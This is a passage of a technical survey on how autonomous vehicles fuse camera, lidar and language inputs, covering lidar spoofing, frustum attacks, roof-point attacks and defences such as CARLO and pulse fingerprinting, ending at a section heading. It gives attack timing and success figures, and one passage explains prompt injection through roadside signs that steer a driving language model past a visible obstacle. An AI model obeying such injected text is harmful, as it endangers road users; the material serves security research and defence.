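# Fusing camera, lidar and language inputs in autonomous vehicles: attacks and secure designs

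## How camera, lidar and language inputs are combined

Most autonomous vehicles, in which software does some or all of the driving, carry cameras, radar and lidar (a scanner that measures distance with laser pulses). The software combines their measurements into one account of the road. Engineers call each kind of input a modality and the combining step fusion. In the past few years, researchers and manufacturers have added text as another modality, which a language model processes. The text may be a passenger's request or a navigation command, and the camera also picks up writing on signs along the road.

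Fusion makes perception more accurate because the sensors fail under different conditions, and many engineers also consider it a defence against attacks. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) state the assumption behind this view: at least one source generally gives the correct result, so if an attacker corrupts one sensor, another can correct the error. But the correct source helps only if the fusion step gives it enough weight. A failure called modality dominance occurs when one modality decides the output even though another carries correct evidence that contradicts it. Whether this can happen depends on fairly small design details, which are easiest to follow in a single scene, where an autonomous vehicle travelling at 10 m/s (36 km/h) approaches a car stopped in its lane 20 m ahead.

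### What the camera and the lidar measure

A camera records a grid of colour values. Each pixel corresponds to a direction, so the image shows the stopped car's bearing, outline and brake lights. It does not give the distance directly, because a small car nearby and a larger one farther away can fill the same pixels.

A lidar sends out an infrared pulse and times the echo. If a car is 20 m away, the echo returns after about 133 nanoseconds. Multiplying half that time by the speed of light gives the range, and the direction of the beam gives the rest of the position. Many pulses produce a point cloud, a set of 3D points, usually each with a reflectance value. The points are accurate but sparse, and they have no colour. *PointPainting* (Vora, Lang and colleagues, 2019) shows a pedestrian and a pole 25 m from the vehicle that look much the same in the point cloud but plainly different in the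 camera image.

### Projecting a lidar point into the image

To compare the two, the software must know which points and which pixels belong to the same object. Calibration supplies that link: it is the known geometry between the sensors, together with the optical properties of the camera. Vora and colleagues use the standard projection, which in full reads

λ · (u, v, 1)ᵀ = M · T · (x, y, z, 1)ᵀ

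Here (x, y, z) is the point in the lidar's coordinates. The 4×4 matrix T rotates and shifts it into the camera's coordinates, and the 3×4 camera matrix M holds the focal length and the image centre. Dividing by λ, the point's depth in front of the camera, gives the pixel (u, v).

Some round numbers, chosen for illustration, show the steps. A lidar point on the rear of the stopped car lies 20 m ahead, 1 m to the left and 1 m below the lidar. The camera sits 0.3 m below the lidar and faces forward, so in camera coordinates (right, down, forward) the point is at (−1, 0.7, 20). With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and an image centre at (800, 450), the result is

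u = 1000 · (−1) / 20 + 800 = 750

v = 1000 · 0.7 / 20 + 450 = 485

Dividing by depth discards the point's distance. A point twice as far away, at (−2, 1.4, 40), lands on the same pixel. Every box that a detector draws in an image therefore corresponds to a frustum, a volume of space that widens with distance, and direction alone does not determine how far along it the object is.

Even small calibration errors can match lidar points to the wrong pixels. If the camera has turned by one degree since its calibration, a lidar point's projection shifts about 17 pixels sideways, or 35 cm at a distance of 20 m. Near the edge of a car, that is enough to match a point on the bumper to a pixel of the road behind it.

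T must also account for the vehicle's motion, because the lidar and camera rarely capture at the same instant. For nuScenes, a driving dataset with several cameras, Vora and colleagues build T from three steps: from the lidar to the vehicle, from the vehicle's position at the lidar's capture time to its position at the camera's capture time, and from the vehicle to the camera. At 10 m/s, the vehicle moves half a metre during a 50-millisecond gap between captures. Without the second step, the software would project the stopped car using its position relative to the vehicle before that movement.

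### Combining measurements, features or finished detections

*Fusion Is Not Enough* (Cheng, Choi and colleagues, 2023) sorts fusion methods by the stage at which they combine the streams. Data-level fusion adds information to a detector's input, feature-level fusion joins the intermediate representations that neural networks have learned, and decision-level fusion merges the results of detectors that ran separately. Terms vary across the literature. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues, 2021) uses "cascaded semantic" fusion for methods in which the output of one sensor's perception adds to another's input, and "integrated semantic" fusion for merging finished results.

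PointPainting is a data-level method in Cheng and colleagues' scheme, although a network processes the image before it is combined with the lidar data. This semantic segmentation network gives every pixel a score for each object class. The software then projects each lidar point into the image and appends the scores of the pixel it hits. In the KITTI dataset, each point has four values (position and reflectance) and there are four classes including background, so a painted point has eight values. The point on the stopped car might carry a score of 0.95 for "car". An ordinary lidar detector, altered only to accept the longer input, then draws the 3D boxes. The image adds class scores to existing points but no new points. If the segmentation network mistakes the car for background, the car's points stay at 20 m with the wrong label.

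Painting helps most with objects that lidar captures poorly. On nuScenes, it raised one detector's mean average precision (mAP, a detection score explained below) from 40.1 to 46.4 out of 100. The gain was 16.8 points for traffic cones but only 1.9 for cars.

Painting keeps only the parts of the image that a lidar point hits. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022) calculate in *BEVFusion* that with a 32-beam lidar this is less than 5% of the camera features. Their feature-level design avoids this loss by moving both camera and lidar features into a bird's-eye-view (BEV) grid. The lidar features are easy to place because their positions are known and only the height has to be removed. For the camera features, the network estimates depth as probabilities over 118 candidate distances between 1 and 60 m, and spreads each feature along its ray in proportion to those probabilities. If the network assigns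 a 70% probability to 20 m for a pixel of the stopped car, the grid cell at 20 m receives the feature at 70% strength, and nearer and farther cells receive the rest.

Six cameras produce about 2 million such points per frame. Collecting them into cells took more than 500 milliseconds with the existing method, and Liu and colleagues reduced the whole step to 12 milliseconds. The software then stacks the camera and lidar features cell by cell and passes them through convolutional layers, which combine neighbouring cells and can compensate for small errors in the estimated depth. The design produces a single set of boxes from the fused features, so there are no separate camera and lidar detections to compare.

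TransFusion, another feature-level system, gives lidar the first word. Bai, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *TransFusion*, object to a fixed link between each lidar point and one pixel, since a small calibration error can push the link off the object and a dark image supplies poor features whatever the link. Their network first finds likely object centres in the lidar features and turns each into an "object query", a vector that describes one candidate. In a first step each query gathers lidar features by attention, a weighted sum whose weights the network computes from the data, and the network predicts an initial box from the result. In a second step the queries gather image features in the same way. A Gaussian mask keeps the search near the place where the initial box falls in the image:

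M(i, j) = exp( −[(i − cₓ)² + (j − c_y)²] / (σ r²) )

The point (cₓ, c_y) is the projected centre of the box, r depends on the box's projected size, and σ sets how far the search spreads. Calibration still determines the rough search area, and attention selects pixels within it. An object with almost no points in the point cloud may never become a query, so Bai and colleagues added a variant in which image features help select the queries.

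Baidu's Apollo, an open-source driving system, is the usual example of decision-level fusion. According to Apollo's *How to add a new fusion system*, the fusion component receives objects that upstream software has already detected and tracked for each sensor, and returns one fused list. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022) names two detectors used in one version of Apollo: SMOKE, a network that estimates 3D boxes from a single camera image, and Mask-Pillars, which works on the lidar point cloud. Apollo changes with each release, so test results apply only to the version tested. *Moving Forward* (2024) reports that by version 9.0 the lidar network was an adapted CenterPoint, and Autonomous Vehicle International describes version 10.0 as adding bird's-eye-view camera perception.

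*Moving Forward* also mentions a Kalman filter as a way to merge Apollo's camera and lidar estimates. The simplest form weights each measurement by the inverse of its variance, so a sensor with a small expected error counts for more. Suppose the lidar measures 20 m with a standard deviation of 0.1 m and the camera measures 22 m with a standard deviation of 1 m. The weights are 100 and 1, and the fused distance is 20.02 m. This is reasonable when neither sensor has been tampered with. If a manipulated lidar reading gave 15 m and the camera correctly gave 20 m, the fused distance would be 15.05 m. A real tracker follows more quantities and can reject implausible jumps, but its estimates of sensor accuracy are based on ordinary errors and don't account for tampering.

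In the research models, too, lidar usually contributes more to 3D detection. Cheng and colleagues list BEVFusion's mean average precision (mAP) as 0.333 with cameras alone, 0.576 with lidar alone and 0.664 with both. For TransFusion, they list 0.655 with lidar alone and 0.689 with both. Cameras can contribute more on other tasks. When Liu and colleagues had their model mark road areas such as crossings and walkways on a map, its score for overlap with the true areas was 56.6 with cameras alone and 62.7 with both sensors, compared with 48.6 for the best lidar-only competitor. Protecting only one sensor would therefore not be enough.

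### From a detected car to the brakes

Every fusion method outputs a box around the stopped car with a position, size, speed and class. Tracking software joins the boxes from successive frames into a path, prediction software estimates where the car will go next (in this scene, it stays stopped), and the planner chooses a trajectory for the autonomous vehicle. In Apollo, the trajectory is a series of waypoints. *Towards Automated Safety Coverage and Testing for Autonomous Vehicles with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) names two standard feedback controllers, PID and LQR, that the control module uses to follow the waypoints by setting the acceleration, braking and steering angle.

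Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on vehicle perception, stress that each module relies on the output of the one before it. To stop within 20 m from 10 m/s, for example, the vehicle must decelerate at a constant 2.5 m/s². If the fused list puts the car at 40 m instead of 20 m, the planner will call for only half that deceleration. The vehicle will then still be moving at about 7 m/s when it reaches the car's bumper, even though the planner and controller both worked correctly with the distance they were given.

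### Drivers built on language models

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and produces text. A vision-language-action model (VLA) also produces a trajectory or a control action. Both work on tokens, which are vectors of a fixed length. For text, the model looks up one vector for each word or part of a word. For images, an encoder divides each image into patches and computes features, and another layer converts these into vectors of the length the language model requires. The model then processes the image and text vectors as one sequence. In each layer, attention updates a token with a weighted sum of the other tokens it has access to, so the word "stop" in an instruction and the image patches that show a stopped car can both affect the same output.

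DriveLM, which Sima, Renz and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a dataset and a driving model of this kind. The dataset arranges questions and answers about a driving scene as a graph. For the stopped car, the perception question might be what is ahead, the prediction question whether the car will move, and the planning question what the vehicle should do. The model receives earlier answers as context for later questions, then describes the intended behaviour in words and finally produces a trajectory. It expresses the trajectory as text-like tokens by dividing the range of possible coordinates into 256 bins and outputting the bin numbers. The graph makes the reasoning easier to read, but it also makes a wrong early answer, such as "the road ahead is clear", part of the input for the decision.

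The DriveLM model takes a single low-resolution image from the front camera and no lidar data. Many language-driven designs also omit lidar, because they build on general-purpose VLMs trained on images and text. EMMA, a research model that Waymo published in 2024, writes trajectories as plain-text coordinates and uses only cameras. Waymo named the lack of lidar and radar as a limitation. LMDrive, by Shao, Hu and colleagues (2023), has an encoder that combines camera and lidar features into a bird's-eye view, condenses them into a few tokens, and passes these to the language model with a navigation instruction such as "turn left at the next junction".

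Whether a multimodal model includes lidar matters considerably for security. A camera-only VLM is multimodal only in that it combines images and text, so it has no independent distance measurement that could expose a mistaken description of the scene. Adding lidar tokens provides one, but the model may still largely or entirely ignore it, because it learns from its training data how much attention to give each kind of token.

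### What Waymo, Nvidia and Tesla disclose

Published models are only a partial guide to vehicles on the road. Research papers tend to cite Waymo, Baidu and Nvidia as users of multi-sensor perception without much detail, and even sensor counts go out of date. Liu and colleagues reported in 2022 that Waymo's vehicles had 29 cameras, 6 radars and 5 lidars. Waymo lists 13 cameras, 6 radars and 4 lidars for its sixth-generation vehicle, along with external microphones.

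Waymo's December 2025 post *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* describes a sensor fusion encoder that combines camera, lidar and radar data over time for fast reactions. A driving vision-language model (VLM) runs in parallel and uses camera data to interpret rare situations, such as a burning vehicle on the road. Waymo trained it with the help of Google's Gemini. Both feed a decoder that predicts the behaviour of other road users and generates trajectories. The post does not explain how the decoder resolves conflicts between the encoder and the VLM, or how much text in the scene can influence a trajectory.

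Nvidia is the most open of the three about its language-driven model. Its paper *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a VLA that takes video from several cameras, the vehicle's recent motion and text, writes out a short chain of reasoning, and uses a separate decoder to produce the trajectory. Nvidia has released the weights of a version with about 10 billion parameters. This version takes no lidar input, whereas Nvidia's Hyperion 10 vehicle reference design, announced in October 2025, has 14 cameras, 9 radars, a lidar and 12 ultrasonic sensors. Nvidia cautions that the released model is for research, is not a complete driving stack, and lacks some important sensor inputs and redundant safety mechanisms. A weakness in the released model is therefore not necessarily a weakness in a production vehicle. How a carmaker would combine the model with lidar-based checks in such a vehicle remains largely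 undisclosed.

Tesla's driver-assistance system relies on cameras, and its production cars do not use lidar, so they do not fuse the two. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads the company's AI software, said at a computer-vision conference in October 2025 that one large network takes in camera video, audio, navigation data and the car's motion, and outputs driving commands. He said such a network can also produce explanations in natural language. Outside researchers cannot inspect the network's weights, and it is unclear from Tesla's public accounts what part language plays in actual driving decisions.

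### Where one input can prevail over the others

In decision-level systems, the critical step is matching detections. The usual rule, given by Khan and colleagues, is to project the lidar box into the image and treat it as the same object as a camera box if their intersection over union (IoU) exceeds a threshold. IoU is the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Suppose the lidar box for the stopped car moves from 20 m to 25 m in the same direction. Its width and height in the image shrink by a fifth, and its IoU with the unchanged camera box is 0.8², or 0.64. The boxes still match at a threshold of 0.5, so a system that takes distance from lidar places the car 5 m too far away. Attackers can exploit this ambiguity by placing false lidar points in line with a real car. Cao and colleagues describe the fusion in Apollo and in Autoware, another open-source system, as hard-coded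 rules for matching and priority. Such rules are easier to read and debug than a neural network, which Cao and colleagues count as an advantage, but a rule that gives one sensor priority does so even when that sensor is wrong.

Feature-level systems have learned weights in place of explicit rules. Cheng and colleagues show the consequence with a small model in which each fused feature cᵢ is a weighted sum of camera and lidar features. If an attacker changes one camera feature by Δ₁ and leaves the lidar data alone, the fused feature becomes

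cᵢ′ = cᵢ + wᵢ,₁ · Δ₁

Every fused feature with a non-zero weight wᵢ,₁ changes, and the correct lidar features remain in the sum but no longer determine it. A printed patch in view of the camera can cause this. The size of the effect depends on the weights, and a modern network has millions of them, so nobody can tell from them in advance which image regions are dangerous. The model is linear and much simpler than a real detector. It is enough to prove that one sensor can influence the result, but experiments are needed to measure how strongly.

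Timestamps determine which camera frame is combined with which lidar sweep. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, 2025) describes the normal procedure. The computer that performs fusion keeps a queue of recent messages from each sensor and selects those with the closest timestamps. Separate encoders turn the selected messages into features, a fusion network combines the features, and an output network produces the detections. The selection uses only the time stated in each message, which may differ from the time the sensor captured the data, so old data with a fresh timestamp is treated as current. Because the data consists of genuine measurements, a check for unnatural-looking data would not detect the problem. Shahriar and colleagues also found that, among the tasks they tested, object detection relies on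 lidar and object tracking relies on cameras, which suggests that a delay in either stream can do harm.

Text opens the remaining route of attack, but only in systems with a language model. While a conventional detector may assign a sign to one of a fixed set of classes, a VLM can read any text the camera captures, and it processes the resulting tokens in the same sequence as the operator's instruction. The model has learned to follow instructions, and the attention calculation itself does not separate commands from evidence. In prompt injection, a language model follows text that arrives as data as if it were an instruction. This text can come from a roadside sign or an altered message to the vehicle. It can determine how the vehicle responds to an obstacle in the lane, even when the obstacle is clearly visible in the image.

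### Datasets, scores and attackers

Most experiments on camera-lidar fusion use one of two public datasets, KITTI or nuScenes. KITTI contains synchronised lidar scans and front-camera images, with 7,481 samples for training and 7,518 for testing, and its detection task covers cars, pedestrians and cyclists. Because its images show only the view ahead, it is of little use for testing how well fusion detects objects beside or behind the vehicle. nuScenes has 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each, labelled twice per second in ten object classes. The recording vehicle carried six cameras covering all directions, a 32-beam lidar and radars. Both datasets are fixed recordings that continue in the same way whether or not the detector finds a stopped car, so an experiment that aims to show a collision needs a simulator or a real vehicle.

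To compute mAP, a program first matches the detections with the labelled objects. KITTI requires a minimum overlap between the boxes, and nuScenes a maximum distance between their centres on the ground. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Lowering the confidence threshold usually raises recall but lowers precision. Average precision summarises this trade-off for one class, and mAP is its mean over all classes, on a scale from 0 to 1 or 0 to 100. A higher value is better, but the score covers thousands of objects, so missing only the car directly ahead barely lowers it.

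Attack success rate, the share of attempts that meet a stated goal, is closer to what an attacker wants, but the goal varies between studies. Cao and colleagues count an attempt as successful if the fusion system misses an obstacle in front of the vehicle. Hallyburton and colleagues also count false objects and cases in which a real object's bounding box moves to another position. Two studies can therefore both report a 90% success rate for quite different events, possibly with different consequences on the road.

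Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's internal parameters and can calculate which change to the input will harm the output most. Cao and colleagues assume such access and argue that an attacker could get it by buying or renting a vehicle and reverse-engineering its software, or by choosing a vehicle that runs open-source code. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks the parameters but may know other things about the target. In the black-box setting of Hallyburton and colleagues, the attacker cannot see the vehicle's processing or tamper with its camera, but knows roughly where the target car is and can inject false points into the lidar data.

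## False lidar points placed in line with a real car

After each pulse, a lidar waits about a microsecond for an echo and treats any light of the right wavelength that arrives in that time as one, whether or not the lidar emitted it. In lidar spoofing, an attacker aims an infrared laser at the vehicle's lidar and times the light to arrive when an echo from a chosen distance would. Every 67 nanoseconds of extra delay moves the false point 10 m farther away. The point's bearing depends on the direction in which the lidar is measuring when the light arrives.

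The simplest spoofing device is a relay, which catches the lidar's own pulse and sends it back late. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) credits Petit and colleagues with the first fake points made this way, and Shin and colleagues with control over where the points appear, even very close to the vehicle. A relay can only place points farther from the lidar than itself, because it has to wait for the pulse. To place them nearer, the device must fire before the pulse arrives, which requires predicting the lidar's firing pattern. This is possible with early driving lidars because they repeat a fixed pattern. Researchers could hold 60 points steady in each frame in 2019 and 200 in 2020.

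Two hundred points are not many, since a single car 25 m away returned 238 in one KITTI scene. But detectors accept much smaller clusters as cars, because a real car mostly hidden behind another also returns few points. Hallyburton and colleagues reproduced the earlier attack by copying the patterns of partly hidden cars into the space 5 to 8 m ahead of the vehicle. The attack fooled three lidar-only detectors at a consistently high rate once the cluster had at least 60 points.

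The same attack mostly failed against fusion models. The camera image shows bare road where the lidar data indicate a car, so it doesn't support the false object. Three of the four fusion models in this test generally accepted fewer than 5% of the false cars. The fourth, EPNet, remained vulnerable. Hallyburton and colleagues attribute this to its poor precision, as nearly 40% of its detections were false even on unaltered data.

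### The geometry of the frustum attack

Hallyburton and colleagues described the frustum attack in a 2021 preprint and presented it at the USENIX Security conference in 2022. The attacker places false lidar points in front of or behind a real car, inside its frustum. The points project onto pixels that show the car, so the camera image appears to support them.

A rule that compares boxes in the image limits the attack somewhat. Take the car stopped at 20 m and a false car of the same size at 30 m, both centred on the same line of sight. In the image, the false car's box is 20/30 as wide and 20/30 as high as the real car's and lies wholly inside it, so the overlap is

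IoU = (20/30)² = 0.44

With a matching threshold of 0.5, the software rejects this pair. A false car at distance d behind the real car passes if (20/d)² is at least 0.5, so it can be up to 28.3 m away. By the same calculation, a false car in front of the real car can be as near as 14.1 m.

An attack within that limit can still cause a collision. If the software replaces the real car with one at 28.3 m, a vehicle travelling at 10 m/s will brake at about 1.8 m/s² instead of the 2.5 m/s² it needs, and will hit the real car at 5.4 m/s. Raising the threshold to 0.8 would cut the maximum distance to 22.4 m, but it would also reject many correct matches, because real detectors draw their boxes imprecisely. The example is constructed, and Hallyburton and colleagues did not test its threshold.

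### Results on eight perception models

Hallyburton and colleagues chose eight models with quite different designs. Three use lidar alone. PointPillars divides the space into cells, PointRCNN works on the points directly, and PIXOR uses a view from above. The other five fuse camera and lidar. Frustum PointNet and Frustum ConvNet are cascaded designs that take a box from a camera detector and search for an object among the lidar points in its frustum. AVOD and EPNet fuse learned features. Baidu's Apollo merges the finished detections from camera and lidar, and the researchers tested it separately in a simulator.

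For the first seven, Hallyburton and colleagues added simulated points to the recording for each car in the KITTI validation set that the model could detect. They varied the number of points from 2 to 200 and their position from 10 m in front of the car to 30 m behind it, which gave more than 75 million attacks. They call a car "attackable" if at least one combination worked. When the goal was a false object, nearly 100% of cars between 15 and 40 m away were attackable in every model, and this held up to 60 m for all but Frustum ConvNet. When the goal was to make the real car disappear, about half the cars at 35 m were attackable in every model except EPNet.

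The type of fusion made little difference to whether a successful attack existed. But attackability is the best result from many tries on the same frame, and an attacker by the road can't repeat a frame. For any single number and position of false points, the success rate was lower and depended on the scene. Attacks failed when the false points were very close to the real car, because the detector merged the two. Attacks worked better on more distant cars, and adding points beyond about 60 helped little.

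The attack needed fewer than 20 false points on average for nearly all models and distances, and sometimes only two. Frustum PointNet resisted it better than the other models at middle distances. A random cluster of points worked about as well as points forming the outline of a car, so the attacker's laser can be fairly inaccurate.

Frustum PointNet is also the clearest example of false points overriding real ones. It expects exactly one object in each frustum, so it draws a single box even when the frustum contains both real and false points. In one example, the real car at 25 m had 238 points. Hallyburton and colleagues added 20 random points about 7 m behind it, and the model drew its box around those instead. They call this a translation outcome because the car seems to have moved.

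### Successive frames and emergency braking

A false object in a single frame usually does little harm, because trackers are designed to follow objects that move plausibly. Hallyburton and colleagues therefore attacked Frustum PointNet together with a Kalman filter whose gate rejects implausible measurements. The gate compares the squared difference between the predicted and measured positions with the expected error, and rejects a measurement if ordinary errors would produce a difference that large only 1% of the time. In one dimension, with an expected error of 0.5 m, it would accept a jump of about 1.3 m. After accepting a jump, the tracker adjusts its estimate of position and speed, so its next prediction is already farther in the attacker's direction.

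The first of two simulated cases was an intersection with a stationary car 35 m away. Over two seconds, the attack inserted ten clusters of 65 points behind that car, positioned to look like another car accelerating towards the autonomous vehicle. The detector and the gate accepted eight of the ten. The resulting track predicted a collision in just over one second.

In the second case, two vehicles drove in line at 25 m/s, and the tracker was already firmly tracking the one ahead. Five clusters of 60 false points, each farther away than the last, made that car appear to pull away in one second. Hallyburton and colleagues say adaptive cruise control would then speed up and close the gap, but they did not run a cruise controller to confirm it.

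The Apollo test did include control decisions. The researchers used LGSVL, a driving simulator with realistic physics. Because they could not alter the sensor data while the simulation ran, they recorded a drive behind another car, added the false points to the recording, ran Apollo on it offline, and replayed Apollo's commands in the simulator. Apollo detected the false points as a new object close ahead, braked hard and stopped in the middle of the lane, even though the camera detector had tracked the real car correctly throughout.

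This single scenario placed the false points in front of the real car. Hallyburton and colleagues also wanted to test points behind it, the more vulnerable region in their KITTI experiments, but found that the Apollo version they used could hardly perform evasive manoeuvres, even with perfect perception. They therefore demonstrated only unnecessary emergency braking on a complete driving system. A collision with a car that had apparently moved away remains an inference from the tracking cases.

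### CARLO, SVF and ShadowCatcher

Researchers had already proposed defences against the earlier kind of spoofing. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* introduced two of them, CARLO and SVF. A solid car blocks laser beams, so CARLO treats a detected box as probably empty if many beams pass through it and hit something behind it. SVF gives every lidar point a confidence score computed from the view ahead, and it requires retraining the detector. ShadowCatcher, a separate proposal, examines the region behind an object, where a real car leaves a shadow with no lidar points.

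Placing a false car behind a real one almost guarantees that a frustum attack will defeat CARLO's test, because the real car blocks the lidar beams and hardly any pass through the false car. Hallyburton and colleagues checked this with nearly 25,000 simulated attacks per defence. The table gives the share of successful attacks that still worked with the defence in place and, for ShadowCatcher, the share of real objects it wrongly discarded.

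| Model | Type | Attacks surviving CARLO | Attacks surviving ShadowCatcher | Real objects discarded by ShadowCatcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | lidar only | 100% | 91.0% | 68.0% |
| Frustum ConvNet | cascaded fusion | 100% | 80.7% | 70.3% |
| Frustum PointNet | cascaded fusion | 99.8% | 57.8% | 96.9% |
| AVOD | feature-level fusion | 100% | 84.9% | 72.9% |
| EPNet | feature-level fusion | 99.9% | 90.5% | 64.4% |

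CARLO did best with PIXOR, where 92.3% of attacks survived. SVF was tried only with PointPillars, and 90.3% survived.

The ShadowCatcher figures deserve some caution because Hallyburton and colleagues had no source code for any of the three defences and wrote their own versions. Their CARLO and SVF matched the published results against the earlier attack, but their ShadowCatcher did worse than its inventors had reported. They attribute the gap to the original evaluation, which tuned settings on the test data and used the true object boxes instead of a detector's output. A defence that discards two thirds of real objects is useless on the road, but the new implementation may have caused some of those losses.

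The test also has a gap, because all its false objects were 5 to 16 m behind the real car. If the false points were in front, as in the Apollo scenario, beams to the real car would pass through the false object, which is what CARLO looks for. CARLO might do considerably better in that case, but Hallyburton and colleagues did not report it separately.

CARLO also gives attackers a new way to hide a car. False points behind a real car look like beams that have passed through it, so CARLO discards the real detection. In tests, 200 randomly placed points hid more than 40% of objects 50 m away. None of the three defences has an independent distance estimate from the camera, which would directly contradict a false car.

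### Points above the roof

A white-box attacker can hide a car without placing any points in line with it. In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion Model in Autonomous Driving*, Yang, Ji and colleagues (2023) added points just above the roof and left the image and the car's own lidar points unchanged. They attacked MVX-Net, a feature-level model that projects each lidar point into the image and attaches the image features at that location to the point.

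An optimisation procedure moves each added point along its beam to reduce the model's confidence in every candidate box that overlaps the car, giving more weight to boxes with more overlap. To keep the result physically plausible, Yang and colleagues allowed only one point per beam, used only the vertical angles at which the lidar measures, and kept the points within a narrow horizontal range.

In a test on 100 cars from KITTI, the model missed 39% of the cars with 20 added points and 99% with 200. Most of the increase came from the first 100 points. In larger samples, distant cars were easier to hide than near ones, probably because a near car returns more points of its own. Cars directly ahead, which the vehicle is most likely to hit, were easier to hide than cars to the side.

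The camera still saw the whole car in every case, so this is a fairly pure case of modality dominance. But all the attacks took place in recorded data. The frustum attack's random clusters can tolerate a laser that misses by some distance, but the roof points have optimised positions, and Yang and colleagues did not measure how much error those positions allow. They also did not test a second fusion model, or whether a tracker would keep track of the car through frames in which the detector missed it.

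### Spoofing a vehicle at 60 km/h

Hallyburton and colleagues ran modest physical experiments. They lined up an older rotating lidar, a target car and a spoofing device, with the device just visible above the car. The device produced a stable cluster of false points in the target's frustum and moved it nearer and farther on command. In some runs the target car moved, but the lidar and spoofer stayed still. The researchers acknowledged that a serious attack would have to follow a moving vehicle, which nobody had fully demonstrated.

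In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) have since removed much of this obstacle. Earlier attacks on moving targets had worked only at speeds up to 5 km/h and distances up to 15 m. The main difficulty is finding a small sensor on a distant car's roof and keeping a laser on it, since an aiming error of one degree misses by 1.7 m at 100 m. Their system, built mostly from ordinary parts, locates the lidar by detecting the lidar's own infrared light. It could aim at a car approaching at 60 km/h from 110 m away.

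Most of their tests hid real objects instead of adding false ones. The attacker floods the receiver with pulses that drown out the real echoes or scatter the points at random. On a test road, this made a detector miss a pedestrian beside the lane in at least 96% of cases until the car was 20 m away, which is roughly the braking distance at 60 km/h, excluding reaction time. In another test, a small autonomous vehicle running Autoware at up to 5 km/h drove into an inflatable car that it had stopped for when there was no attack.

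The injection test is more relevant to the frustum attack. Sato and colleagues placed a false wall in front of a car driving at 60 km/h. The wall averaged about 1,000 points at a distance of 20 to 30 m, five times as many as Hallyburton and colleagues had assumed, so the number of points no longer seems to limit the attack. The Autoware vehicle, driving at 15 km/h, stopped in front of such a wall and stayed there until the attack ended.

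Neither test involved a camera check, because all the detectors used lidar alone. Sato and colleagues also did not try to keep a cluster in line with another moving car, which is harder than producing a wall fixed to the road. They consider fusion with other types of sensor a possible mitigation, but far from sufficient. According to the survey *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), removing a lidar object can lead to a collision only if lidar dominates the fusion. Whether it does would have to be tested for each system.

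### Lidars that randomise or code their pulses

The false wall worked only on a 2017 lidar with a fixed firing pattern. Many newer models vary the timing of their pulses, originally to keep neighbouring lidars from interfering with each other. *Navigating Threats* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2024) lists this feature in five of the six newer lidars it compares and in none of the three older Velodyne models. It prevents a device that fires in advance from matching the timing of the pulse it is imitating. If the lidar shifts each pulse by up to 100 nanoseconds, false points meant for one distance spread over as much as 15 m and no longer form a cluster. Sato and colleagues consider this an effective defence against synchronised injection. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026), which uses false points to attack a vehicle's estimate of its own position, also describes such lidars as an effective countermeasure.

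Random timing does little against flooding, which needs no synchronisation. For this, some lidars have a second protection called pulse fingerprinting. As Sato and colleagues infer from their measurements, the lidar sends two pulses with a randomly chosen interval and accepts only echoes with the same interval. A flood of pulses can still match it by chance. In their idealised model, the probability is

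P = min(1, Tα / TA)

where Tα is the timing error that the lidar tolerates and TA is the interval between the attacker's pulses. If the tolerance is a quarter of that interval, a quarter of the attempts succeed. A tighter tolerance therefore protects better, and a faster attack does more damage, up to the point where the attacker's laser overheats and loses power.

Sato and colleagues avoided the overheating by flooding only while the lidar was scanning the object they wanted to hide. Against two lidars with fingerprinting, ordinary flooding removed at most about 20% of the points in the attacked area, while the new method removed at least 96%. Outdoors, it kept the detector from finding a stationary car 12 m away in 98% of frames over 15 seconds.

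At 60 km/h, the reported success rate was 100% beyond 40 m but only 50% between 20 and 30 m, partly because the device sometimes failed to register the lidar's pulses. Even without an attack, the detector found the pedestrian only 49% of the time in that closer range, so the 50% is about what one would expect if the attack had no effect there.

*Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (2026) also addresses the overheating problem. It uses "frustum attack" differently, to mean disturbing the points in an object's frustum so that a lidar-only detector misses the object. Attacking the whole frustum is powerful but can overheat the equipment, so the study picks out the parts that matter most to the detector.

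Sato and colleagues expect the random pattern of points in a flood to be fairly easy to recognise, and suggest that the vehicle could at least slow down. Recovering the scene may be harder. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) argues that the finished point cloud under such an attack is close to random noise with no usable structure, so it works from the full recorded light signal instead.

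The most recent proposal adds a second secret to the pulse pair. Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues (2026), in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit*, describe a lidar chip designed to vary both the interval between the two pulses and the ratio of their strengths. The receiver accepts a pair only if

|Δt̂ − Δt| ≤ τ and |r̂ − r| ≤ ε

where Δt and r are the interval and ratio the lidar sent, Δt̂ and r̂ are the measured values, and τ and ε are the tolerances. Distance and a dark surface weaken both pulses equally, so the ratio survives the journey as long as the receiver isn't saturated. Pulses that match the interval by luck will usually have the wrong ratio.

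When the target was a pedestrian at 40 m, flooding destroyed every measurement without the check, but 73% were correct with it. The experiment was preliminary. Nonaka and colleagues scanned an indoor scene twice at different laser strengths and applied the check to the recordings afterwards, so the chip has not yet authenticated pulse pairs in real time. They also tested only the original flooding attack.

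They also say that defending against an attacker who relays the lidar's own pulses would require additional measures. A relay responds to each pulse as it arrives, so random timing doesn't stop it, and it could in principle return a pair of pulses with the interval and ratio intact. The false points always appear farther from the lidar than the relay, which suits a frustum attack from a device on the target car. Neither Hallyburton and colleagues nor Sato and colleagues tried to inject points into a lidar with these protections, so it is unclear whether such a relay would catch enough beams to form a usable cluster.

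## False evidence that camera and lidar agree on

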